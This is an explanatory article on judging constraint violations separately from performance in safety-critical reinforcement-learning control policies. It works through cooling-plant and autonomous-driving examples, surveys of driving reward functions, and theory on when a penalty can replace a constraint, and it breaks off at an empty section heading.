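# Judging operating constraint violations separately from performance in safety-critical control policies

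## What does it mean to judge constraint violations separately?

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating when the room is cold. For harder jobs, such as running a cooling plant, a power grid or a vehicle, engineers can have a computer learn the rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. These systems also have operating constraints, which require a measured quantity such as temperature, voltage or distance to stay within a stated range. A policy can do its job very well but be bad at staying within the constraints, so anyone choosing between policies needs a way to take both into account.

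Judging constraint violations separately means estimating a policy's violations on their own and rejecting the policy if they exceed a set amount, however well it performs. Another common practice is to subtract a penalty for each violation from the policy's performance and judge the policy by the single resulting number.

### Reward, violation cost and limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains policies by trial and error. At each time step, the policy observes the system and acts, and the training program computes a reward, a number the designer has defined so that larger is better. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, such as a day of operation or one car journey. Weather, demand and luck vary from run to run, so the quantity of interest is the expected return, J_r(π) for a policy π. Here J_r measures performance, which is the benefit the operator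 wants, minus ordinary running costs but before subtracting any penalty for violations.

A violation cost is a signal, separate from the reward, that records how often, how long or how far the system breaks a constraint. It is usually measured in units other than money, such as collisions or minutes. The expected total cost of a run under policy π is J_c(π). The limit, d, is the largest value of J_c that the operator will accept. A policy is feasible if its true violation costs are all within their limits.

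The running example is a cooling plant, with invented figures. A controller sets the chillers and fans. Its performance is the number of euros it saves per day. Its constraint violation is the number of hours per day that the temperature spends above a fixed ceiling, and the limit on that violation is an average of 0.1 hours, or six minutes, per day. ("Limit" always means this 0.1 hours, not the temperature ceiling.) Electricity and compressor wear are ordinary running costs, so they count toward performance.

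### Two decision rules

With these symbols the two practices are short enough to set next to each other:

| Penalised score | Gate |
|---|---|
| Choose the policy with the largest J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) | Choose the policy with the largest J_r(π) among those with J_c(π) ≤ d |

The penalty weight λ converts a unit of violation cost into lost reward. In the cooling plant, λ is measured in euros per hour. The gate is the test J_c(π) ≤ d, which a policy must pass before anyone looks at its performance.

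Suppose the team has two candidate policies.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Euros saved per day | 400 | 340 |
| Hours per day above the ceiling | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Penalised score at 100 euros per hour | 350 | 335 |
| Penalised score at 200 euros per hour | 300 | 330 |
| Gate at 0.1 hours | fails | passes |

If the team prices overheating at 100 euros per hour, it would install policy A, which overheats the building for half an hour a day, five times the limit. At 200 euros it would install B, and the choice switches at about 133 euros. The gate rules out A at any price, so the team doesn't have to decide what an hour of overheating is worth.

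The rules also differ when every candidate is bad. Some policy always has the highest penalised score, but all of them may well fail the gate, in which case the old controller stays in use.

Penalties are still appropriate in some cases. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue strongly for constraints wherever a requirement is non-negotiable, but they accept that a penalty is often the better tool for a soft preference or for a quantity with no clear threshold. If the cooling operator merely prefers quiet fans, a small penalty for noise is fine. The dispute is over requirements that the operator would not knowingly give up for better performance.

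### Four points at which separation can happen

"Separate" can describe several different stages of a project, and a team may separate at some of them and not at others.

The earliest stage is specification, when someone defines what counts as a violation and how much of it is acceptable. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, requires every threshold to come from a physical reference, a safety standard, a hardware limit or an earlier benchmark, and never from the behaviour of the policies under evaluation. Without this rule, a team could observe its preferred policy and set the threshold so that the policy just passes.

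Researchers often set the limit to an arbitrary value, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They instead chart how much return a policy can achieve at each level of violation cost on a given task, and use the chart to recommend limits. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, where the aim is a test that is neither trivial nor impossible. It would be a poor way to set the limit for a real plant, because the temperature that damages equipment does not depend on how much money a policy can make by exceeding it.

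Separation can also happen in training. A designer may include the penalty in the reward, so that the learning algorithm receives one number per step. Or the designer may supply reward and violations as two signals and let the algorithm adjust their relative weight until the policy meets the limit.

The next step is estimation, in which the team runs the finished policy and records what it does. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), another robot benchmark, records two yes-or-no facts for every episode: whether the robot completed the task, and whether a hard safety violation occurred. This gives four outcomes (safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure) and keeps task completion from hiding a violation. The benchmark also reports a combined score, which counts only safe successes and discounts them for accumulated safety cost, as a secondary summary. Keeping it secondary is wise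 because the score can rank a more dangerous robot higher, even though unsafe successes earn no credit. In a hypothetical case where the discount is zero, a robot that finishes 80% of its tasks safely and the other 20% with a violation scores 0.8, while one that finishes 70% safely and stops harmlessly in the rest scores 0.7.

The last step is the decision on release, where the gate applies. A manager who has both the performance and violation estimates can still accept more violations in exchange for better performance, so estimating violations separately does not by itself create a gate. A policy that passes the gate may still be infeasible, because the gate tests an estimate of J_c and the true value may be higher.

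Estimating a policy's violations and deciding whether to release it do not depend on how the team trained it. Suppose the cooling team trains ten policies, each with a different penalty weight in its reward. It then runs them all in the simulator, logs euros and hours in separate columns, discards every policy above 0.1 hours and keeps the one that saves the most among the rest. This is still a gated decision, even though every policy was trained with a penalty. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) uses similar reporting. It gives a score that adds the task objective and the constraint penalty together, and also a violation rate over 100 held-out episodes, where an episode counts as violating if it incurs any constraint penalty.

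Conversely, a team can train with a carefully designed constraint and then publish only the return. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns readers never to evaluate safe reinforcement learning by final reward alone.

### Where the idea comes from

Safety engineers drew the distinction long before anyone applied it to learned policies. Leveson, in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, separates a system's goals from its constraints, which limit how it may achieve those goals. NASA's *System Safety* pages describe agency-level thresholds for the maximum tolerable risk to a crew.

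The clearest official statement of the gate is probably *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It describes a region of risk that is "unacceptable whatever the benefits", barring exceptional reasons, and a region below it where people may weigh benefits against precautions. The suggested boundary for most workers is a one in 1,000 chance of death per year. HSE explains that weighing costs against benefits is not enough by itself because it sets no upper bound on risk. HSE also records the complaint that fixed limits can push decisions towards unrealistic worst cases and protection at disproportionate cost. Its framework therefore applies the limit first, then weighs costs against benefits for risks below it.

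The mathematical form came from operations research. In *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Altman (1999) studied how a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, can minimise one cost while keeping the others under stated bounds. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem with one reward to maximise and one or more violation costs to keep within limits. The gated rule is the same problem restricted to the policies a team has.

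### The argument for separate specifications

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI argued that safety specifications should be separate from performance specifications, and that constraints are the natural way to write them. They proposed the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the standard way to state safety requirements in reinforcement learning. They also released a set of simulated robot tasks. One of their rules for comparing agents on those tasks ranks every agent that fails its constraints below every agent that satisfies them.

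Making a system safe in practice means keeping it away from hazards, which a constraint specifies directly. A penalty specifies how much reward would make up for a hazard. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable. Under a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

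Their main technical reason concerns the choice of λ. A designer usually knows what safety level they want but not which weight will produce it. According to Ray and colleagues, there is no invertible map between the two that anyone can check before running the learning algorithm. Too small a weight gives an unsafe policy, and too large a weight may give one that learns nothing useful. The cooling table shows the same problem on a small scale. B overtakes A at a weight of 133 euros per hour, which is the difference between the policies in euros (60) divided by their difference in hours (0.45). Nobody knows these differences until both policies exist, and the limit of 0.1 does not enter the calculation. An exercise in Bista's textbook has returns of 90 and 70, violation costs of 12 and 5, and a limit of 8. The preferred policy switches at a weight of about 2.9, which again does not depend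 on the limit.

Later experiments support the claim. Spoor and colleagues trained policies at 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated tasks and found that the best weight depended heavily on the task. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to be cut to half its parameters, where searching for a penalty weight that achieved this took seven full training runs.

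Searching for a penalty weight requires a stated limit and a separate estimate of the violation cost, because without them the team would not know when to stop. Anyone who tunes the weight responsibly is therefore already judging violations separately, even if a fast simulator might make seven runs a minor inconvenience. Ramirez and colleagues add a point about accountability that holds however easy training becomes. Raising a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight has the same effect but can pass for routine tuning.

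Ray and colleagues give two further, less general reasons. First, a fixed weight does nothing to keep the system safe while it is still learning, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy. This matters a great deal for a policy that learns on the real plant, but hardly at all for one that learns in a simulator. They also argue that safety requirements saturate, meaning that once the violation cost is low enough, reducing it further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit specifies that point, which a weighted sum cannot do. HSE would not go so far, since it expects operators to keep reducing a tolerable risk for as long as that is reasonably practicable. Ray and colleagues' own ranking of agents does not fully follow their saturation argument either, because it counts a lower rate of violations during training as an advantage even between two agents that both satisfy the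 constraint.

A serious objection from research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as its users intend, is that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward function to the cost function. Reward functions are notoriously easy to get wrong. But somebody also has to write the cost function for each constraint, and a mistake there can produce an unsafe agent too.

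They reply that constraints are compatible with the methods alignment researchers favour. If a system can learn a reward function from human judgements, it can learn a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that splitting the specification into what to do and what not to do makes the safety part easier to learn and reuse. A reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

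The reply is reasonable, but it grants the objection's main point. If the cooling plant's only thermometer hangs beside an air vent, a policy can record zero hours above the ceiling and pass any gate based on that reading while the far end of the room overheats. Judging violations separately does make such a mistake easier to find, because an engineer can check the thermometer and the 0.1 hours without first separating them from the price of electricity.

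## How can a penalised score hide an unsafe policy?

A penalised score is least reliable when breaking the constraint greatly improves performance. Suppose the cooling team trains three new policies, unrelated to the earlier pair, and still allows an average of at most 0.1 hours per day above the ceiling.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros saved per day | 900 | 1,300 | 1,700 |
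| Hours per day above the ceiling | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Penalised score at 500 euros per hour | 890 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Penalised score at 700 euros per hour | 886 | 880 | 1,070 |
| Penalised score at 1,000 euros per hour | 880 | 700 | 800 |
| Gate at 0.1 hours | passes | fails | fails |

At a weight of 500 euros per hour, the ranking is exactly backwards. Policy C comes first even though it overheats the building for 54 minutes a day, nine times the limit. A suspicious engineer might raise the weight to 700, which moves A just ahead of B but leaves C first by a comfortable margin. A overtakes C only at about 909 euros per hour (800 euros divided by 0.88 hours).

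The figure of 909 depends on how much money C saves by overheating, not on how harmful the heat is, so it changes with the price of electricity. If the price doubles and all the savings double with it, the weight must exceed 1,818 for A to win. A team that had settled on 1,000 when electricity was cheap, and had rightly installed A, would now score C above A, at 2,500 to 1,780, although no policy keeps the building any warmer than before. The gate admits only A, however much C saves.

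A larger penalty weight would fix this particular case. A large enough weight may not always exist, and even where it does, the team would have to know before training how much a violation can improve performance.

### How information disappears from the score

In the table, savings offset violations, and neither amount can be recovered from the score alone. At 500 euros per hour, policy B scores 1,000, but so does a policy that saves 1,000 euros and never overheats. A manager who sees only the scores cannot tell them apart. Driving researchers often go further and combine violations of different severity. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest safety term subtracts one hand-picked amount for any collision, so a slow scrape gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed.

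A policy can score well and still be unsafe. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions and revises them after seeing the results. One resulting policy, for a simulated robot that scratches a patient's itch, earned at least 75% on the reward function supplied with the task. Yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. Watching videos would not have reliably caught this, because contact force is hard to see. On the assistive tasks, people's ratings of whether the robot had done its job correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36). That correlation is rough because only two people, both authors of the study, did the rating, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their ratings.

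Averaging can make a frequent failure look negligible. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on recorded traffic scenes about nine seconds long. Each car received 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 each time it collided or left the road. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.81% of cars reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. If each of those cars incurred one penalty, collisions lowered the average reward by only about 0.003, leaving it at 0.99 out of a possible 1. Yet the cars crashed about once every 30 minutes of driving. Cornelisse and colleagues report the collision rate separately and state that it falls well short of human driving, which a reader could hardly infer from a score of 0.99.

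Estimating violations separately does not fully solve this problem, because a violation cost can also be an average. A cooling policy that keeps the temperature within limits all year, except during one 36-hour breakdown, averages just under 0.1 hours of violation a day and passes the gate. An operator who cares about such events needs a different measure of violation, such as one based on the worst days.

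A penalised score can also hide a violation that happens long after the action that caused it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that multiplies a future reward or penalty once for every step of delay. Suppose the cooling policy acts once an hour with a discount factor of 0.99. An hour of overheating a week from now, priced at 700 euros, then counts as only 129 euros today. If the policy saves 200 euros this afternoon by draining the plant's store of chilled water, and this causes an hour of overheating a week later, its training score rises by about 71 euros, although the owner is 500 euros worse off at the team's own price.

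Driving policies act many times a second, so discounting shrinks future penalties sooner. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) lists one reward function that subtracts 100 points for hitting another vehicle, with ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.9. A collision five seconds ahead lowers the discounted score by about half a point, while driving at 60 km/h earns 60 points in a single step.

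Many simulators also end the run at a collision, which can spare the policy any losses that would have followed. Another reward function in the same article, for a simulated roundabout, subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second to hurry the car along, and 10 points for a collision. A car that waits behind an obstacle for the last 30 seconds of its time limit loses 30 points, but it would lose only about 10 by driving into the obstacle. Abouelazm and his co-authors warn of the same problem.

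Ending the run can also have the opposite effect. If the rest of the drive would have earned positive rewards, losing them is itself a punishment. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that a car learned to drive safely even with a collision penalty of zero, as long as no reward followed a collision. The effective penalty for a crash therefore depends on the reward expected from the rest of the run, which changes from moment to moment even though the weight in the reward function stays fixed.

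Other rules about what happens after a crash also change the effective penalty. *CRAFT* (2026), a method for refining driving policies, penalises only the first collision in a simulated drive. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) is stricter. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, its return for that whole 3.2-second stretch of driving becomes −5, regardless of any progress it made. This is a sensible design, and close to a gate. But training still averages over many stretches, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of collision lowers the average return by only a thousandth of the gap between −5 and a normal return. Slightly faster driving in the other 999 stretches may make up for that.

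### Driving rewards that score a crash above parking

Knox and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that published reward functions have this problem. They surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could evaluate only nine of the reward functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

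The test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably any passenger, regulator or pedestrian would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is an extreme case of a penalised score that can hide unsafe driving. It gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a drive that crashes halfway scores 501, while a car that stays parked scores 0. Nearly all of the deduction for the crash comes from a separate penalty of 2 for leaving the lane.

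One of the seven papers is about a racing video game, where a crash injures nobody. Without it, the count is six of eight, which is little better.

### Indifference points

The other two reward functions ranked the parked car above the crash, as they should. To find out how much risk they tolerate, Knox and colleagues added a third drive, in which the car arrives safely, and asked how often the car would have to arrive safely for driving to be worth as much as parking. Writing G for the return of a drive, they solved

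G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

for p, which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crashes)] / [G(arrives) − G(crashes)].

This p is the indifference point. Only policies that arrive safely more often than p have a higher expected return than a parked car.

In their worked example, a crash returns −10, parking −5 and a safe arrival 10. Driving then matches parking when p is 5/20, or 0.25, which means one safe trip for every three crashes. They convert this to kilometres per crash. For each crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) safe trips, here a third of one, and also drives half a trip before crashing. If a trip is 1 km long, that is 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per crash.

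For a reward function designed for crossing intersections, the article estimates returns of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for staying put and 0.8 for success. The indifference point is 0.83, which means 0.11 km per collision on a route of about 20 metres. The strictest of the nine reward functions belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, where a crash at typical speed returns about −2,342. (The article prints −515.71, which does not match its own formula, but the results that follow are right.) Even with a penalty this large, the indifference point is 0.96, or 1.02 km per collision on 40-metre routes, because a car that stays put for two minutes loses 120 points to the time charge, while a successful trip loses only 31.

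Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American crash statistics. Drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre, and a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more multiplies the risk of a crash by about 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old and still score as well as a parked car.

The calculation involves a lot of guesswork. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers discount rewards in training, and they assumed a 1 km route wherever a paper gave no length. The human figures include only crashes reported to the police. Still, such errors would have to combine to a factor of 2,000 to close the gap between the strictest reward function and the human figures, and to an even larger factor for the others.

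The survey does not show that the trained cars crashed this often. All nine reward functions give a safe arrival a higher return than a crash, so an algorithm that can find a way to avoid crashing gains by doing so. But the reward functions cannot settle whether a car is safe enough to leave the parking space, which is the decision that matters before release. Knox and colleagues also found that most of the papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane centre, compared their policies on measures other than the return. When such a policy crashes often, a reader cannot easily tell whether the algorithm learned badly or learned exactly the behaviour that the reward function scores highest.

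### Newer reward functions

The surveyed papers date from 2017 to 2020, and driving policies have improved a great deal since. No newer survey appears to repeat the test across the field, but some recent papers include enough of their reward functions for a rough check. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a reward of 25 for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. For a collision, it subtracts a random amount between 0 and 3 plus a tenth of the car's speed.

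If a parked car scores 0, driving and parking have the same average score when the number of safe trips per crash equals the loss from a crash divided by the reward for arriving.

| Reward function | Safe arrival | Crash | Safe trips per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0.4 |
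| The same, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0.6 |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, harshest setting | 1 | −3 or worse | 3 or more |

These figures are only indicative, because they leave out smaller reward terms, such as those for progress and comfort, and any risk control applied outside the reward function. But the gap between them and the record of human drivers is very wide. Cornelisse and colleagues cite a figure of about 800,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. Their reward function is more lenient than the table suggests, because the run continues after a collision. A car that hits something once and still reaches its goal earns 0.25, which is more than it would earn by staying parked.

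Yet fewer than 1% of their cars collided. Evidently, training with a small penalty can produce a fairly careful policy when careful driving also reaches the goal, as it usually does in these scenes. The table is therefore not a forecast of crash rates.

Some low penalties are also deliberate. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) varied the weights at random so that their simulated streets contained both reckless and cautious drivers. For evaluation, they set every weight to its maximum and counted each kind of infraction separately on CARLA benchmarks. The counts exposed a fault in the reward function. The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the incoming lane and penalises the car for crossing it. Some cars learned to run the light without being penalised by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the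 end of the line.

Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and estimated that about 16% were of this kind. Most of the rest arose because the benchmark and the simulator define running a red light differently. A larger red-light penalty would not have reduced the swerving, because the training signal recorded no violation to penalise. A gate that used the simulator's own count would have missed the swerving too. Finding the loophole required a second, independent definition of the violation.

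### Do large penalties teach the car not to move?

The usual defence of small collision penalties is that large ones ruin learning. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so with a large penalty it scores worse by driving than by standing still. The algorithm may then settle on standing still before the policy learns to drive competently.

*DriveMind* (2025), which compares several reward designs for simulated driving, describes one that subtracts 1 for a collision and rewards nothing else. Unsurprisingly, cars trained on it end up at almost zero speed, since moving earns nothing. A more relevant design rewards forward driving but penalises collisions heavily, and it produced comfortable but often overcautious driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which even a parked car earns.

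Knox and colleagues reply that a team can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or add temporary rewards to guide learning. They also object to choosing a lenient penalty and keeping it. The largest penalty that won't make a policy freeze depends on how well it currently drives, so a weight that suits a beginner will be too small for a competent driver. The definition of the task, however, should not change with the learner's skill. They therefore suggest setting the true collision weight to reflect the level of risk people would accept on real roads, then starting training with a smaller weight and gradually raising it to the true one.

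The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it and list a demonstration as future work. Even if they are right, the objection is about training, and a team can still apply a strict gate to a policy trained with a small penalty. A policy that keeps the car parked would pass the gate but rank last on performance among the policies that pass, so the team should use it only if no other policy passes.

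### Tuning until the result looks right

Designers can also lose a safety requirement less visibly, by adjusting the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used some form of trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms and tried again until they were satisfied.

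Knox and his co-authors accept tuning the weights by trial and error when watching a policy teaches the designer something new about what the task requires. Otherwise, they argue, the weights come to fit one algorithm, training length and set of test conditions. They suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial ones. If so, a weight that looked adequate in the trials may be too small for the final policy, which has had more time to find violations that raise its score despite the penalty.

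If the cooling team tuned its weight this way, by watching a few simulated days without comparing the hours with the limit, it might well decide the building seemed comfortable and stop at a weight of 700, with policy C.

Tuning is also difficult for professionals. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a standard simulated landing task. Every participant studied 15 pairs of recorded landings, knew which landing in each pair an expert preferred, and could see each landing's return under the current weights. The five participants who had only this information adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their final reward functions landed on the pad 20% of the time.

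The other six also saw a score, based on a measure introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), for how well their reward function's ranking of the landings agreed with the expert's. They made 44 adjustments on average and reached 63%. The size of the improvement is very uncertain because there were so few people and the standard error in each group was about 20 percentage points.

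The agreement score applies the crash-or-park comparison to many pairs of drives, and checking it before training takes little effort. It can reveal a reward function that ranks a crash above parking, but only if that pair is included. Even a reward function that ranks every pair correctly can give its highest return to a policy that breaks its limit, because rankings of individual runs do not specify how often the bad runs may occur.

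## Can a large enough penalty replace a constraint?

A penalty can replace a constraint in some problems, because some penalty weight gives the best policy within the limit the highest penalised score. In other problems no weight does this, and raising the weight only moves the choice from a policy that breaks the limit to one that is needlessly cautious.

### When a penalty is enough

Suppose the cooling controller has a single dial. Turning it up lets the building overheat for longer and saves more money, but each extra minute saves less than the one before. If x is the number of hours per day above the ceiling, let the savings be 300 + 500x − 500x² euros, for x up to half an hour. The limit is still 0.1 hours, so the best setting within it is x = 0.1, which saves 345 euros. At that setting, further overheating would save money at a rate of 400 euros per hour.

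If we replace the limit with a charge of 400 euros per hour, the penalised score is 300 + 100x − 500x². This is highest at x = 0.1, so the penalty gives the same answer as the constraint.

The rate of 400 is the optimal multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable performance rises as the operator loosens the limit. Ramirez and colleagues state the general result for convex problems. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. In the cooling plant, this amounts to diminishing returns. If the quantity to minimise and the constraint functions are all convex, and multipliers exist at the best solution within the limits, that solution also minimises a weighted sum of these functions, with the multipliers as weights.

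The team still has to set the right penalty. At 300 euros per hour, the best setting is 0.2 hours, twice the limit. At 450, it is 0.05 hours, which gives up about 21 euros a day in savings that the limit would allow. The right penalty, 400 euros per hour, is the slope of the savings curve at the limit, which the team would rarely know before solving the constrained problem.

A penalty weight is much easier to choose when the limit is zero. No policy can overheat the building for less than zero time, so in principle the weight can't be too large. The team only has to know whether some finite weight is large enough.

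Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study this case for systems that must never enter a set of failure states. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and that each action in a given state always has the same result. They also assume that the system starts in a state from which it can avoid failure forever. An earlier theorem that they build on shows that, under these conditions, there is a finite penalty above which every policy that is optimal for the penalised problem is also optimal for the constrained one.

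When rewards are bounded and discounted, a policy can gain only so much by failing, and every step onto a path that must end in failure incurs at least some minimum penalty. A large enough penalty weight makes that minimum exceed anything the policy could gain by failing.

The penalty may have to be very large, however. If it is applied only at the failure itself, the required penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps between failure becoming unavoidable and the failure happening. A car sliding on ice, for example, may be certain to crash well before it does. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash 100 steps after it becomes unavoidable counts for 37% of its nominal penalty. If the crash comes after 1,000 steps, the penalty would have to be about 23,000 times as large to offset the discounting. Massiani and colleagues note that a signal that penalizes danger earlier can reduce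 the required penalty, and that very large penalties can make training with neural networks numerically unstable.

One theorem covers algorithms that add a bonus for random behaviour, as many popular ones do to encourage exploration. The optimal policy then gives every action some chance, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. But for any small probability δ, a large enough finite penalty keeps the chance of each unsafe action below δ. A policy that always takes the most likely action, which is often what engineers deploy, is perfectly safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold. With a fixed penalty, however, a large enough bonus makes the policy unsafe again.

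The assumption about chance matters most for a real plant. If a compressor can break down at any moment, there may be no policy that can guarantee the building never overheats, and then the theorem does not apply.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, allow for both chance and a limit above zero. To do this they change what the policy observes and what it pays for. The policy sees a running total of its violation cost. It pays nothing as long as the total stays within the limit, and if a run ends above the limit, it pays λ times the whole total. Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy keeps its expected violation cost within the limit whenever

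λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ̄) / φ*.

Here Ψ* is the best return with no constraint, and Ψ̄ is the best return if no run may exceed the limit. φ* is the limit minus the most that runs within the limit can contribute to the average violation cost under any policy. Suppose the cooling plant could save 400 euros without a constraint and 330 if no day could exceed 0.1 hours, and the days within the limit could contribute at most 0.08 hours to the average. Then φ* is 0.02 hours, and a weight of 70/0.02 = 3,500 euros per hour is enough.

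The theorem guarantees a feasible policy, which may be far from the best one. The limit applies to an average, but the penalty applies to every run that exceeds it, which tends to make the policy more cautious than the limit requires. The formula also fails if some policy can use up exactly the limit on every run, because φ* is then zero. In practice, Jiang and colleagues use an algorithm that lowers λ by 5% at a time while recent runs stay within the limit, rather than relying on the formula.

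A different penalty provably gives an exact equivalence, in which the optimal policy for the penalised problem is also the best policy under some cap on the share of runs that exceed the limit. But the cap depends on the penalty weight λ, so a team that starts from a required cap still has to search for the matching λ.

### An example with two states

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a tiny example in which no penalty weight works. A run starts in a left-hand state with probability 0.75 and otherwise in a right-hand state. On the left, the policy can stay, which earns nothing, or cross to the right, which earns 1. On the right, it has no choice and earns 1. Crossing has a violation cost of 1, staying on the left has a cost of 0, and starting on the right has a cost of −1, a credit. The expected violation cost must not exceed zero. Only the first step counts.

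Let p be the probability that the policy stays when it starts on the left. Then

J_r = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

J_c = 0.75(1 − p) − 0.25 = 0.5 − 0.75p.

The policy is feasible if J_c ≤ 0, which requires p ≥ 2/3. Performance falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy stays with probability 2/3, crosses with probability 1/3, and earns 0.5.

The penalised score is J_r − λJ_c = 1 − 0.5λ + 0.75p(λ − 1). It rises with p if λ is above 1 and falls with p if λ is below 1.

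| | Always crosses (p = 0) | Stays two times in three (p = 2/3) | Never crosses (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Violation cost (limit 0) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Penalised score at λ = 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Penalised score at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Penalised score at λ = 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.525 |

Any penalty weight below 1 selects the policy that always crosses, which breaks the limit, while any weight above 1 selects the policy that never crosses, which earns half of what the limit would allow. At exactly 1, every policy scores 0.5, so the score doesn't show which policies are feasible.

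Tuning the penalty more carefully would not help. The best feasible policy here has to choose at random, but a problem with a single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness. So no single reward on these states and actions can make the random policy the only best policy.

Szepesvári concedes that people are reluctant to accept randomness in applications such as self-driving cars, where they expect to be able to explain and reproduce a decision. If the operator rules out randomness, only the policy that never crosses is feasible, and maximizing the penalized objective with any weight above 1 produces it. So the example is weaker evidence against penalties than it first appears. But banning randomness halves performance here, and in larger problems, checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently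 in every case.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example. A robot patrols two regions with a base between them. From the base, it must move to one of the regions at the next step. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available options with equal probability at every step, so that the robot spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

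Suppose we replace the two requirements with a reward for each step spent in a region, and a step at the base earns 1. If both regions earn less than 1 per step, the robot returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves half for the two regions together when they need two thirds. If a region earns more than 1 and more than the other region, the robot goes there and never leaves. If both earn exactly 1, every way of moving around scores the same. A robot with memory could meet the requirements without randomness by repeating a cycle of two steps in one region, one at base, two in the other region and one at base. But with both rewards at 1, that cycle scores no better than never leaving the first region.

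### Why a zero duality gap does not rescue the method

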